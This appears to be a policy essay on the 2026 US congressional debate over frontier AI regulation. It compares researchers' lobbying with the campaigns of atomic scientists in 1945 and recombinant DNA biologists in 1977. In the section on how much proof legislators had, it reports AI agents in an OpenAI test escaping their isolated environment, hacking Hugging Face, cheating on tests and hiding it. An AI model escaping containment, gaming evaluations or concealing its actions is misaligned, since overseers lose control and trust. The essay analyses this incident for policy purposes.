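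The senators drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Hawley mainly wanted companies to pay for damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, supported him and suggested strict liability for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst, from opposite parties, worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate without controls. Technical expertise could not settle that disagreement, because it was about what the Chinese government would do.

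On 5 October the New York City Council held its own hearing on AI risk, with witnesses from AI companies and people who had recently left them. A city has little power over a model trained in another state, whereas Cambridge could stop recombinant DNA work in 1976 because the laboratories were within the city. But a council can give researchers a public platform when Congress is away, as it was that week.

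### Federal action after the midterm elections

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill. The bill would let the government block a model only if a judge approved and there was an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. It would also override some state laws, including California's. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Democratic senator Maria Cantwell proposed federal safety standards, continuous testing and independent audits before release, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes. Her fellow Senate Democrats Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced a bill on managing AI risks, according to PYMNTS's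 *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

The elections on 3 November changed the prospects for all these proposals. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. AI legislation therefore has voters in every district, for whom the atomic scientists had relied on women's clubs and farmers' organisations. But voters who dislike a data centre near their homes do not necessarily want the audits and evaluations that researchers ask for.

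Trahan used her stronger position to rewrite the FRONTIER Act. Her outline, released on 19 November, would turn the pre-emption clause into a "floor", letting states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Kennedy had likewise defended stricter local rules against Harvard's lobbyists. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

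Members also started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of more than two dozen from both parties. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. A special House committee is less certain. Semafor reported that month that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. McMahon's special committee had closed off May–Johnson's easiest path through the Senate, so a committee on AI could matter a good deal. But researchers have little say over whether Congress creates one.

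Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, when he asked Congress to require risk assessments, place outside evaluators inside companies, and let the government halt any model too powerful to contain, according to the Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also wanted a law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These requests overlap heavily with those Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn made in September. It will now be harder to tell whose advice Congress is taking, since the companies and their critics are asking for some of the same things.

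Congress had still not agreed on a bill in early December. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press report of 4 December, lists standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting and kill switches among the leading ideas, but finds no consensus on which would survive. Members also disagreed about pre-emption. Russell, who had asked the Senate for licensing more than three years earlier, was still warning that the race to superintelligence was "comparable to playing Russian roulette". Sanders told the Senate that week that AI was a national emergency. He cited Bengio, Hinton and two former Google DeepMind researchers, according to UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency*.

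The AI measures most likely to pass before the end of 2026 were limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, which members of both parties wanted to add to the annual defence bill. Amodei supported three such proposals, but they gained much of their support because of a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China. All other pending bills will lapse in January. Sponsors will then need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Trump, who has resisted anything that might slow the industry, could still veto a bill that passed, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

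### What researchers asked for and what became law

The table sets researchers' main requests beside what Congress had done by early December 2026 and what California's SB 53 requires.

| Request | Who made it | Congress | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licence to develop advanced AI | Russell, 2023 | In the Blumenthal–Hawley framework; not enacted | Not required |
| Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Hinton, Bengio and Russell, supporting SB 1047 in 2024 | A similar duty in the Senate draft of September 2026; not enacted | Developers publish safety plans and must follow them |
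| Outside audits or evaluation | The same three in 2024; Hobbhahn, 2026 | In the FRONTIER Act; not enacted | Not required |
| Reports of safety incidents | The same three in 2024 | In the FRONTIER Act; not enacted | Required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Saunders, 2024 | In Grassley's bill; not enacted | Required |
| The ability to shut a system down | Russell, 2023 | In Lieu's bill; not enacted | Not required |
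| A slower pace of development | Hinton and Kokotajlo, 2026 | A pause and a ban proposed by Sanders; not enacted | Not addressed |

Researchers have won rules that make companies disclose more, but only at the state level. All their requests to let a government stop a company from training or releasing a model have failed so far.

Researchers' endorsement of a law does not show that they caused it to pass. SB 53 passed in California with Anthropic's endorsement, although SB 1047 had failed there with more famous supporters. SB 53 asked much less of companies, which probably explains the different result better than anything researchers said in 2025. The campaign for SB 1047 may still have helped indirectly, because Newsom promised to find another approach when he vetoed that bill, and Wiener came back to hold him to it.

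Better evidence of influence would be a clause that researchers proposed before it appeared in a bill and that nobody more powerful wanted. The closest candidate is Trahan's requirement for audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors. Hinton and Kokotajlo both warned about this use of AI in September, and Trahan added the requirement in November. But on 9 September, a week before Hinton spoke to senators, OpenAI had also cited the risk that AI could accelerate its own development when calling for mandatory national rules.

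## Do AI researchers have the unity, independence and access that the earlier campaigners had?

AI researchers who lobby today get a hearing in Washington more easily than the atomic scientists did in October 1945. But they agree with one another less, and many work for the companies that new laws would regulate. How much this matters depends on the campaign's goal. The atomic scientists began by stopping a bill, and most of the biologists who lobbied wanted to stop or weaken one. AI researchers mostly want a new law, which is harder to get while eminent colleagues argue against it.

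### How far each group agreed

The atomic scientists agreed on only a few points. Drueding describes the ideas behind the site associations as vague, but finds that their members firmly believed that there was no secret to keep and that only international control could prevent an arms race. These beliefs were enough to unite them against the May–Johnson bill. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the bill, but once Truman had dropped it, no rival to McMahon's bill remained for them to defend.

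The biologists disagreed in public before any federal bill had a chance of passing. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate, describes the first Cambridge hearing, in June 1976, where Mark Ptashne, who defended the research, appeared alongside critics such as Ruth Hubbard and Jonathan King. James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, and Paul Berg both wrote to the mayor to try to prevent a ban, but the council imposed a moratorium. Biologists did better in New York, where the legislature passed a restrictive bill but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977 as a limit on academic freedom. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) credits "furious lobbying" by Norton Zinder and others.

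Carey's veto resembles Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported and Li, Ng and LeCun opposed. In both states, scientists who wanted no new law had to persuade only the governor. A split among experts usually helps whoever opposes changing the law, because a politician who hears famous people on both sides has a good excuse to wait. This helped the Federation in 1945, when it was trying to stop a bill.

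The employees' letter of July 2026 seems to show far more unity than there was over SB 1047. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But the signers were a small part of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a count from the evening of publication in which they made up 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and presumably include many people who do no research, so the share among researchers must be higher. It is probably still far below the 90 per cent of scientific workers that the Federation claimed.

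The signers also disagreed about what should happen next. Their letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One signer at OpenAI, Dean Ball, said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. His colleague Leo Gao described a deadly race that the world must coordinate to slow. Thezvi admires the letter's ambiguity and thinks it was deliberate, since a blunter text would have lost signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for longer than most, called it "softpedaling".

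I think Soares and thezvi are each right about a different stage of a campaign. A vague request is a sensible way to show legislators that concern is widespread. But a bill has to specify who may stop whom from doing what, and the signers have not shown that they agree on that.

### Who employed the campaigners

In the autumn of 1945 many of the atomic scientists still worked at Army sites, but they could go back to universities, and there was no private atomic industry for them to own shares in. They wanted a law that would let them publish and choose their own research, and no version of it would have made them rich. The government had power over them through secrecy rules, and later through clearances and research money.

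The biologists depended on NIH grants, so they unsurprisingly preferred NIH's rules to those of a new commission. Their commercial interests were small in 1976 but grew quickly. Ptashne later founded a company, the Genetics Institute, which in late 1980 began planning a laboratory in Somerville, next to Cambridge. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the local industry, quotes a letter to the city in which the company blamed the early safety fears on "left wing radicals" and on politicians who wanted headlines. Ptashne said he was willing to swallow anything the company made. His business can hardly explain what he told the Cambridge council in 1976, but anyone who heard him in 1980 had reason to discount what he said.

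Many AI researchers hold shares in the companies concerned while the law is being written. Their employers can also restrict what they say. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

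Bengio and Russell are freer to speak because they work at universities, but they see less of what happens inside the companies. The atomic scientists had recent inside knowledge and no financial stake in the law. The AI researchers closest to that position are those who have just resigned from the companies, and their knowledge goes out of date within months.

### Organisation and access

The Federation had people in Washington who could respond to Vandenberg's amendment within weeks. The biologists had a professional society and the universities' lobbyists. Both groups could study a new draft and send someone to argue about it.

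An open letter's signers have agreed only to its text, so nobody can speak for all of them when a senator offers half of what they want. Advocacy groups fill some of the gap. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for mandatory independent evaluation of models and for safety standards that the government, not companies, would set and enforce (ARI 2026). Five individuals also signed, including Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Alexander Turner. None of the organisations is a professional society of AI researchers, and several, such as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, work mainly on other subjects.

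The Federation also had allies who were not scientists, but it was at the centre of its coalition and could decide which clauses to fight over. If the organisations in the 2026 coalition cared more about children's chatbots than about catastrophic risk, the few researchers on the list would have little power to hold them to the original request.

AI researchers have good access to individual members of Congress. The week before the recess, ten representatives, three of them Republicans, asked the House leadership to take up AI legislation immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* lists Obernolte and Trahan among them. The ten based their request on the companies' own disclosures, including OpenAI's admission that for about a week it had not known that its model had hacked Hugging Face. Researchers had warned of such incidents for years,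 but this one gave members a specific event to cite in a letter to the Speaker.

AI researchers have much worse access to the White House than the earlier campaigners had. That same week, President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". The atomic scientists had allies in John Snyder's office, and the biologists were in an even better position because Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, largely shared their view of the research. The AI industry figures who negotiated with the President in 2026 were chief executives.

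### The opposition and its money

The War Department, which opposed the atomic scientists, could draft bills, send generals to testify and decide what counted as secret, but it could not spend money on elections. The environmental groups that fought the biologists had neither official power nor much money, and relied on Senator Kennedy. AI researchers who want strict rules face companies that can spend heavily and that employ many of them. In that respect they are closer to the physicists than to the biologists, whose opponents had no say over their careers.

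Much of the companies' election money goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put its funding at $125 million and listed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among its donors. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Scripps News reported that its arm Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

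Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports total spending of $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections. The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic congressional primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

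After that race the networks became more careful. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

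He may have been too pessimistic from the industry's point of view. Money spent on safe seats buys goodwill with people who are certain to be in Congress, and a state legislator considering sponsoring the next RAISE Act will remember what happened to Bores. Still, the elections gave members little reason to think that supporting AI safety would lose them votes. It may be more awkward for the researchers that so much of the money on their side comes from Anthropic. The company stipulated, according to Sledge, that its donation to Public First's nonprofit could not go towards elections, but Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million himself.

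### Belfield's forecast, six years later

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) tries to explain why AI workers had won several disputes and to assess whether they would keep winning. In the best-known case, about 3,000 Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a contract to supply AI to the Pentagon. Within a few months, the company announced that it would not renew the contract.

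Belfield analysed AI researchers partly as an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and want similar policies. A standard example is the scientists who influenced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Drawing on earlier research, Belfield listed five conditions under which such a group persuades governments. The issue must be uncertain and prominent, and the experts need access to decision-makers. They do better when good data exist and their aims fit those of existing institutions, when they act early or on technical stages of policy, and when they are more credible and united than their rivals.

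He also treated AI researchers as workers bargaining with employers. Their bargaining power depends on how much the company would lose by refusing them, and it was high in 2020 because skilled researchers were scarce. Confidentiality agreements and the lack of unions weakened their position.

Belfield said which conditions he expected to last, though he did not claim to know the outcome. The table compares his expectations with the record up to December 2026.

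| Condition | Belfield's expectation in 2020 | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to decision-makers | Would probably continue | Good in Congress, poor with the President |
| Chance to shape the debate early | Would shrink as the subject became more political | Shrank; AI became an election issue with its own super PACs |
| Unity among researchers | Uncertain, and a crucial question | Agreement on preparing to slow down, little on whether to do so |
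| Companies' need for skilled staff | Would probably continue, though less so if work became more routine | Companies say that AI now does much of the coding |
| Confidentiality agreements | Would probably go on limiting what staff could say | Employees protested in 2024; California has since protected whistleblowers |

He did well on politics, but his main omission was the possibility that AI might take over part of the researchers' work. Nolan notes that by June 2026 Anthropic's models were writing most of the code the company added to its software. If that continues, a threat to resign will put less pressure on an employer. The automated research that the July signers fear would therefore also weaken their bargaining power, which is a reason for them to use that power soon.

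The 2026 letter fits badly into Belfield's picture of workers against managers, because Amodei signed it and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. OpenAI's statement said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", so the endorsement did not commit it to any action at the time. Nolan reports a more sympathetic explanation from experts, that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals. Altman also told a podcast after the Hugging Face breach that "we may have to pace" development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

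Belfield's appendix helps explain why the success over Maven has been hard to repeat. He describes employees as a "veto player", someone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Google needed its engineers' labour to do military work, so they could stop the work by refusing. Congress doesn't need anybody's labour to leave AI unregulated. Employees could still use their veto against their own companies, for instance by refusing to work on automating AI research, but the signers of the July letter did not threaten to.

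### The charge of self-interest

All three groups asked for things that would have suited them. The physicists wanted freedom from secrecy rules they hated, and the biologists wanted no federal inspectors in their laboratories. Critics accuse AI researchers of wanting rules that would protect their employers from competition. LeCun's warning about "capture" is a version of this accusation, and thezvi mentions opponents who dismissed the July letter as a product of greed or delusion, but doesn't answer them.

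The usual argument that regulation keeps newcomers out, because only large companies can afford auditors and lawyers, applies only weakly to the bills that Congress has been considering. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that the draft Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June 2026 put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up would therefore have avoided nearly all of these duties. Developers above the threshold would have had to admit independent auditors every six months and could have faced fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

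The charge is more plausible where rules would affect models that anyone can download. In July 2026 Anthropic did not sign a public letter in favour of open models. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Amodei responded by calling for a crackdown on industrial-scale "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Amodei cited the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models. But a crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's business whether or not it improved safety.

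One way to test the charge is to look for requests that the researchers' employers would dislike. Kokotajlo, who no longer has an employer to protect, asked the Senate to make companies use much less computing power for AI research. The organisations and researchers behind the ARI letter wanted states to keep the right to pass stronger laws, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would override some of those laws. The July letter fails this test because two of the main employers endorsed it. So the charge has some force against the July letter but much less against people who have left their employers.

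The earlier scientists also asked for limits on their own work. Berg and other leading biologists called for a pause in 1974, and the physicists who campaigned for the Acheson–Lilienthal report wanted to hand all dangerous atomic work to a world authority. Neither group was simply protecting its freedom to do research. Yet many of the biologists who accepted the pause opposed Kennedy's inspectors three years later, so a person's willingness to accept one limit is a poor guide to why they oppose another.

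AI researchers usually answer the charge by pointing to people who gave something up. Hinton left Google, and Jacob Coxon, who according to Carson had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up his equity. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers in general. Resigning is easier when other employers want you, but giving up shares in a fast-growing company is a real cost.

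Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he believes what he says, but weak evidence that he is right. The best way to test a claim made by someone with a stake in it is to have someone without that stake check it. The infectious-disease specialists at Falmouth did this for the biologists' claims in 1977. METR and Redwood Research did something comparable for the Hugging Face breach, but only on OpenAI's terms, as Carson points out.

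### Pre-emption in 1977 and now

In 1977 the scientists who lobbied generally wanted federal law to override local rules, whereas many of the researchers who lobby today want to preserve state laws, and companies are asking for federal law to override them. The arguments have hardly changed. In 1977 Time reported scientists' relief that a "hodgepodge" of local restrictions had become less likely. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warned of a "patchwork" that could disrupt innovation.

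The sides have switched because Cambridge was regulating the biologists themselves in 1977, whereas AI companies are in that position now. On this issue, the best modern parallel to Harvard's lobbying is therefore the work of trade groups such as the Computer and Communications Industry Association, rather than that of Hinton or Kokotajlo.

The proposed compromises are similar too. The 1978 House clause allowed stricter local rules only where health or the environment required them. *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*, a Harvard Crimson report, quotes a consultant for the university as "pleased" with the bill. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let states set stricter rules, but without making them prove the need, so it would leave them considerably more freedom. It could still cause disputes, because somebody would have to decide which of two quite different laws is "more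 protective".

Supporters of pre-emption have also tried to make it acceptable by setting time limits. The House bill on recombinant DNA was to run for two years, and Obernolte and Trahan's first draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three. At a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but let states keep their powers over matters such as deepfakes and fraud.

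The industry's complaint has some substance. Broadband Breakfast cites the trade association's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, based on its own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. Its president, Matt Schruers, argued more convincingly at the December debate that inconsistent rules are hardest on small companies.

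AI researchers probably have less to fear from deadlock in Congress than the biologists did. The lack of a federal law left Harvard exposed to regulation by the Cambridge council, but today it leaves in force the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which contain most of what researchers have won so far. A weak federal law that overrode these state laws could be worse for researchers than no federal law. Pre-emption is the companies' main demand, and agreeing to it is the most valuable concession researchers can offer.

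### Does technical knowledge give scientists authority over policy?

Arthur Compton told the younger atomic scientists to make clear that they spoke on politics as citizens. Many of them ignored him, and Drueding argues that they claimed expert authority over everything nuclear, from the laboratory to foreign policy. The Franck Report based its signatories' claim to be heard on their knowledge of the science and their long "preoccupation with its world-wide political implications". Oppenheimer criticized such confidence in 1965, when he said that physicists had "had the pride of thinking we knew what was good for man", and that this was "not the natural business of a scientist".

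Kennedy objected to the Asilomar meeting on democratic grounds. He thought the biologists there were making public policy, and *Germ Line Gene Editing* quotes his complaint that "they were making it in private". His objection would hold even if all their technical judgements had been correct, because people who might bear a risk have a claim to help decide whether to accept it.

Drueding defends the atomic scientists with the French sociologist Bruno Latour's idea that modern societies pretend to keep nature and politics apart while constantly producing things that belong to both. The atomic bomb clearly belongs to both, so she thinks Compton was asking for a separation that could not exist. She also notes that fear of anti-Communist attacks led the movement to adopt Compton's rule in its last years and tell members to label political opinions and keep them apart from scientific facts. In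 her view, a large and politically active scientific community gives better guidance than a few advisers the government picks.

She is right that nobody could have discussed the May–Johnson bill without mixing physics and politics, but knowing the physics didn't necessarily make anyone good at the politics. The Franck Report was much better on how soon other countries could build a bomb than on what Stalin wanted, and the biologists who made recombinant DNA were not the best judges even of its health risks.

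The same distinction is useful for AI. When Marius Hobbhahn tells senators that models already communicate in ways people cannot clearly follow, he is reporting on something he studies. A researcher who says that China would agree to slow down, or that strict liability is better than licensing, may well be right but has no special claim to be believed. The probability that AI will kill everyone is harder to classify, because estimating it takes both technical knowledge and guesses about what companies and governments will do. Hinton and LeCun know the same science but disagree widely about this probability, which suggests that the science is not enough to settle it.

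Some of the researchers accept this limit. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, said that democratic processes should decide how fast AI progresses, and that the public and policymakers could not do so without better information. His claim is more modest than the one Drueding finds among the atomic scientists, and easier to defend. On this view, researchers have a duty to tell legislators what they know but no right to decide what happens next.

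AI researchers also have a reason to speak that has more to do with inside knowledge than with scientific expertise. According to Time, the 2024 employee letter argued that companies know about risks they need not disclose to governments, so only current and former staff can hold them to account. An office manager who had seen the same documents as a researcher would have the same claim to be heard. If a law made companies report incidents and admit outside auditors, legislators would need to rely less on employees' word.

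## Is AI enough like fission or gene splicing for the same kind of law to work?

A copy of the Atomic Energy Act or the NIH guidelines would probably fail to control AI. The Act worked because the government already owned nearly everything that went into a bomb, and the guidelines worked because most laboratories depended on federal grants. AI companies own their computers and pay their own researchers, and anyone who gets the file containing a model can copy it. Congress could still adapt parts of the older laws, mainly licensing and the control of scarce materials.

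### How much proof legislators had

In October 1945 members of Congress argued about who should control atomic bombs, but nobody doubted that the bombs worked, because two had just destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1977 nobody could name a person whom recombinant DNA had harmed, and the E. coli strain K-12 looked safer the more specialists studied it. Legislators considering AI are somewhere in between, with evidence that AI systems sometimes act against their makers' wishes but only forecasts of the worst outcomes. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI's future had a one in four chance of going "really, really badly", according to the Associated Press. Yann LeCun thinks the existential danger is an illusion, and neither man has a measurement that could settle the matter.

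The best evidence so far comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It launched about 10,000 agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in an isolated computing environment. Some of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. In the Senate testimony that Liu reports, Chris Painter of METR said that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 had taken part in the break-in. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of a larger effort, in which the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it.

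Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, argued that the breach had shattered the belief that existing safety practices could contain such systems, but he also noted that OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test. The breach could therefore be an ordinary case of a company handling something dangerous carelessly. Senator Josh Hawley treated it roughly that way when he said that a company should pay for the damage its products do. A non-profit group has already sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research instead called the recent incidents "our warning shots". The attempts at concealment support his view, since presumably nobody at OpenAI had asked for them.

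The breach did not prompt Congress to act as Hiroshima had. OpenAI disclosed it in July, but Hawley did not open his investigation until the second week of September, when he cited "new, disturbing evidence", according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Jacob Coxon resigned that same week. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* describes lawmakers as reacting to both events, so it is hard to say how much the breach would have achieved alone. By 16 September the window for passing a law before the elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Hawley's hearing at the end of the month ended without agreement on what to do next, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue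 AI’ Incident*.

The lack of a law by early December 2026 proves little, because less than five months had passed since the breach. McMahon took about that long after Hiroshima to introduce his bill. The more important difference is that in 1945 the President, the War Department and the scientists all wanted a law and disagreed about its contents, while in 2026 the President preferred voluntary promises. By November, House Democratic committee leaders had asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, but no statute required the companies to comply.

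Congress waited to legislate on recombinant DNA, and the evidence then removed much of the reason to act. That precedent may not hold for AI. The specialists at Falmouth were studying a strain of bacteria that would be the same the following year, whereas a finding that one AI model is safe is much weaker evidence about its successor. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. The incidents of 2026 also gave AI researchers more to worry about, while the new results of 1977 had made biologists less worried.

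### What there was to control

Hatz collects the main criticisms of the nuclear analogy. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is software, so it is hard to detect. Private companies lead its development, which is fast and hard to predict, and governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Critics often raise these points against proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Hatz replies that learning why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself useful. That seems right, but the differences make some policies much harder to apply to AI than others.

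| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Recombinant DNA, 1977 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Government laboratories and their contractors | Mostly universities with federal grants | Private companies |
| Scarce ingredient | Uranium, and the plants to process it | None | Advanced chips |
| What an inspector could look for | Mines, large plants and radiation | Laboratory equipment and practices | Data centres and chips |
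| Whether the product can multiply | No | Yes, bacteria reproduce | Yes, anyone with the file can copy it |

On the last row, AI is closer to gene splicing than to fission. The owner of stolen plutonium can discover the theft by weighing what remains, but a developer may not notice that someone has copied a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, because the originals are still there. Biologists faced a similar problem with bacteria and dealt with it partly by using strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory. AI developers have no dependable equivalent, since a copied model will run on any sufficiently powerful computer.

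### Government ownership of materials

The 1946 Act made the commission the owner of all fissionable material and of nearly all the plants that produced it. A similar law for AI would have to start with chips. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who argue that this lets governments control chips in a way they can't control data or algorithms. A government could count chips, license their sale or, at the extreme, own them. Hatz also cites Baker, who thinks that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

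Full government ownership of AI would probably fail because of its cost and political opposition. In 1946 the government already owned the atomic plants, so its monopoly took little away from anyone. Today Congress would have to buy or seize property from some of the world's richest companies, and many of the chips used for AI also do ordinary work for other businesses.

A government that owned every advanced chip in the country would still control only part of the danger. Sastry and colleagues note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of a trained model. Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, so controlling chips can slow the development of new models but does little to control copies of existing ones. Better methods may also reduce the number of chips a developer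 needs. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal limits on AI regulation, expect development to become possible on less specialised hardware.

This last problem also affects the current bills, which cover models according to the number of computing operations used to train them. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems above 10²⁵, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. As methods improve, developers will be able to make equally dangerous models that fall below these thresholds, unless somebody keeps lowering them.

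A milder form of material control has a better chance. The 1946 Act required licenses for transfers of mined uranium, and Congress could restrict chip sales in much the same way. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says Congress may limit chip exports before the new members arrive, and the National Law Review rates export controls among the AI measures most likely to pass. Congress is closer to copying this part of the atomic model than any other. But the limits would apply to sales to China, while the researchers' campaign is mostly about what American companies do with the chips at home.

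### An AI version of Restricted Data

In 1946, after giving up on separating basic science from technique, senators created Restricted Data, a category of information that is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. A similar law for AI would probably cover the methods for training more capable systems, and it would punish anyone who published them without permission.

Mark and Scher think this would need a new statute, because no agency now has the power to classify private AI research. The statute would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Courts call a government order against future publication a prior restraint and presume it is unconstitutional. Under the test Mark and Scher take from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. The judge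 who stopped *The Progressive* from printing its article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979 knew what such bombs could do. Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of what AI could do. A government lawyer could now cite the Hugging Face breach, which happened ten months after they wrote, but a break-in at one company is far from irreparable damage to the country.

Enforcement would also be difficult. Most of the people who knew atomic secrets in 1946 had worked at guarded sites. AI researchers have published much of their work for years, and some AI can be developed on a personal computer. Soviet spies got secrets even from the guarded sites, and Hatz cites Ord, who concludes from this that an AI laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would still lose its key ideas to rivals.

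Mark and Scher record one case in which secrecy probably helped. In 1940 physicists held back a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But this secret was a single number, and the few people who knew it chose to keep it. A law on AI would have to cover thousands of researchers, many of whom would object.

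AI researchers who cite the atomic scientists also have good reason not to want this part of the Act. Painter asked senators for more public information about what models can do, how well safeguards work and what has gone wrong. A broad secrecy law would give companies an excuse to withhold this information.

### Safety rules tied to grants

Researchers had to follow the NIH guidelines because NIH could take away their funding. Congress could easily do the same for AI by attaching safety rules to research grants. Those rules might take effect quickly, since Mark and Scher list grant rules among those that agencies may issue without the usual public comment period.

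Rules attached to federal grants would mostly miss the companies that can afford to train the most capable models, because those companies don't need the grants. University researchers depend on the grants but can't afford to train such models. The government could put conditions on its contracts with the companies, but a company that disliked the conditions could give up the contract, as Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 when its employees objected.

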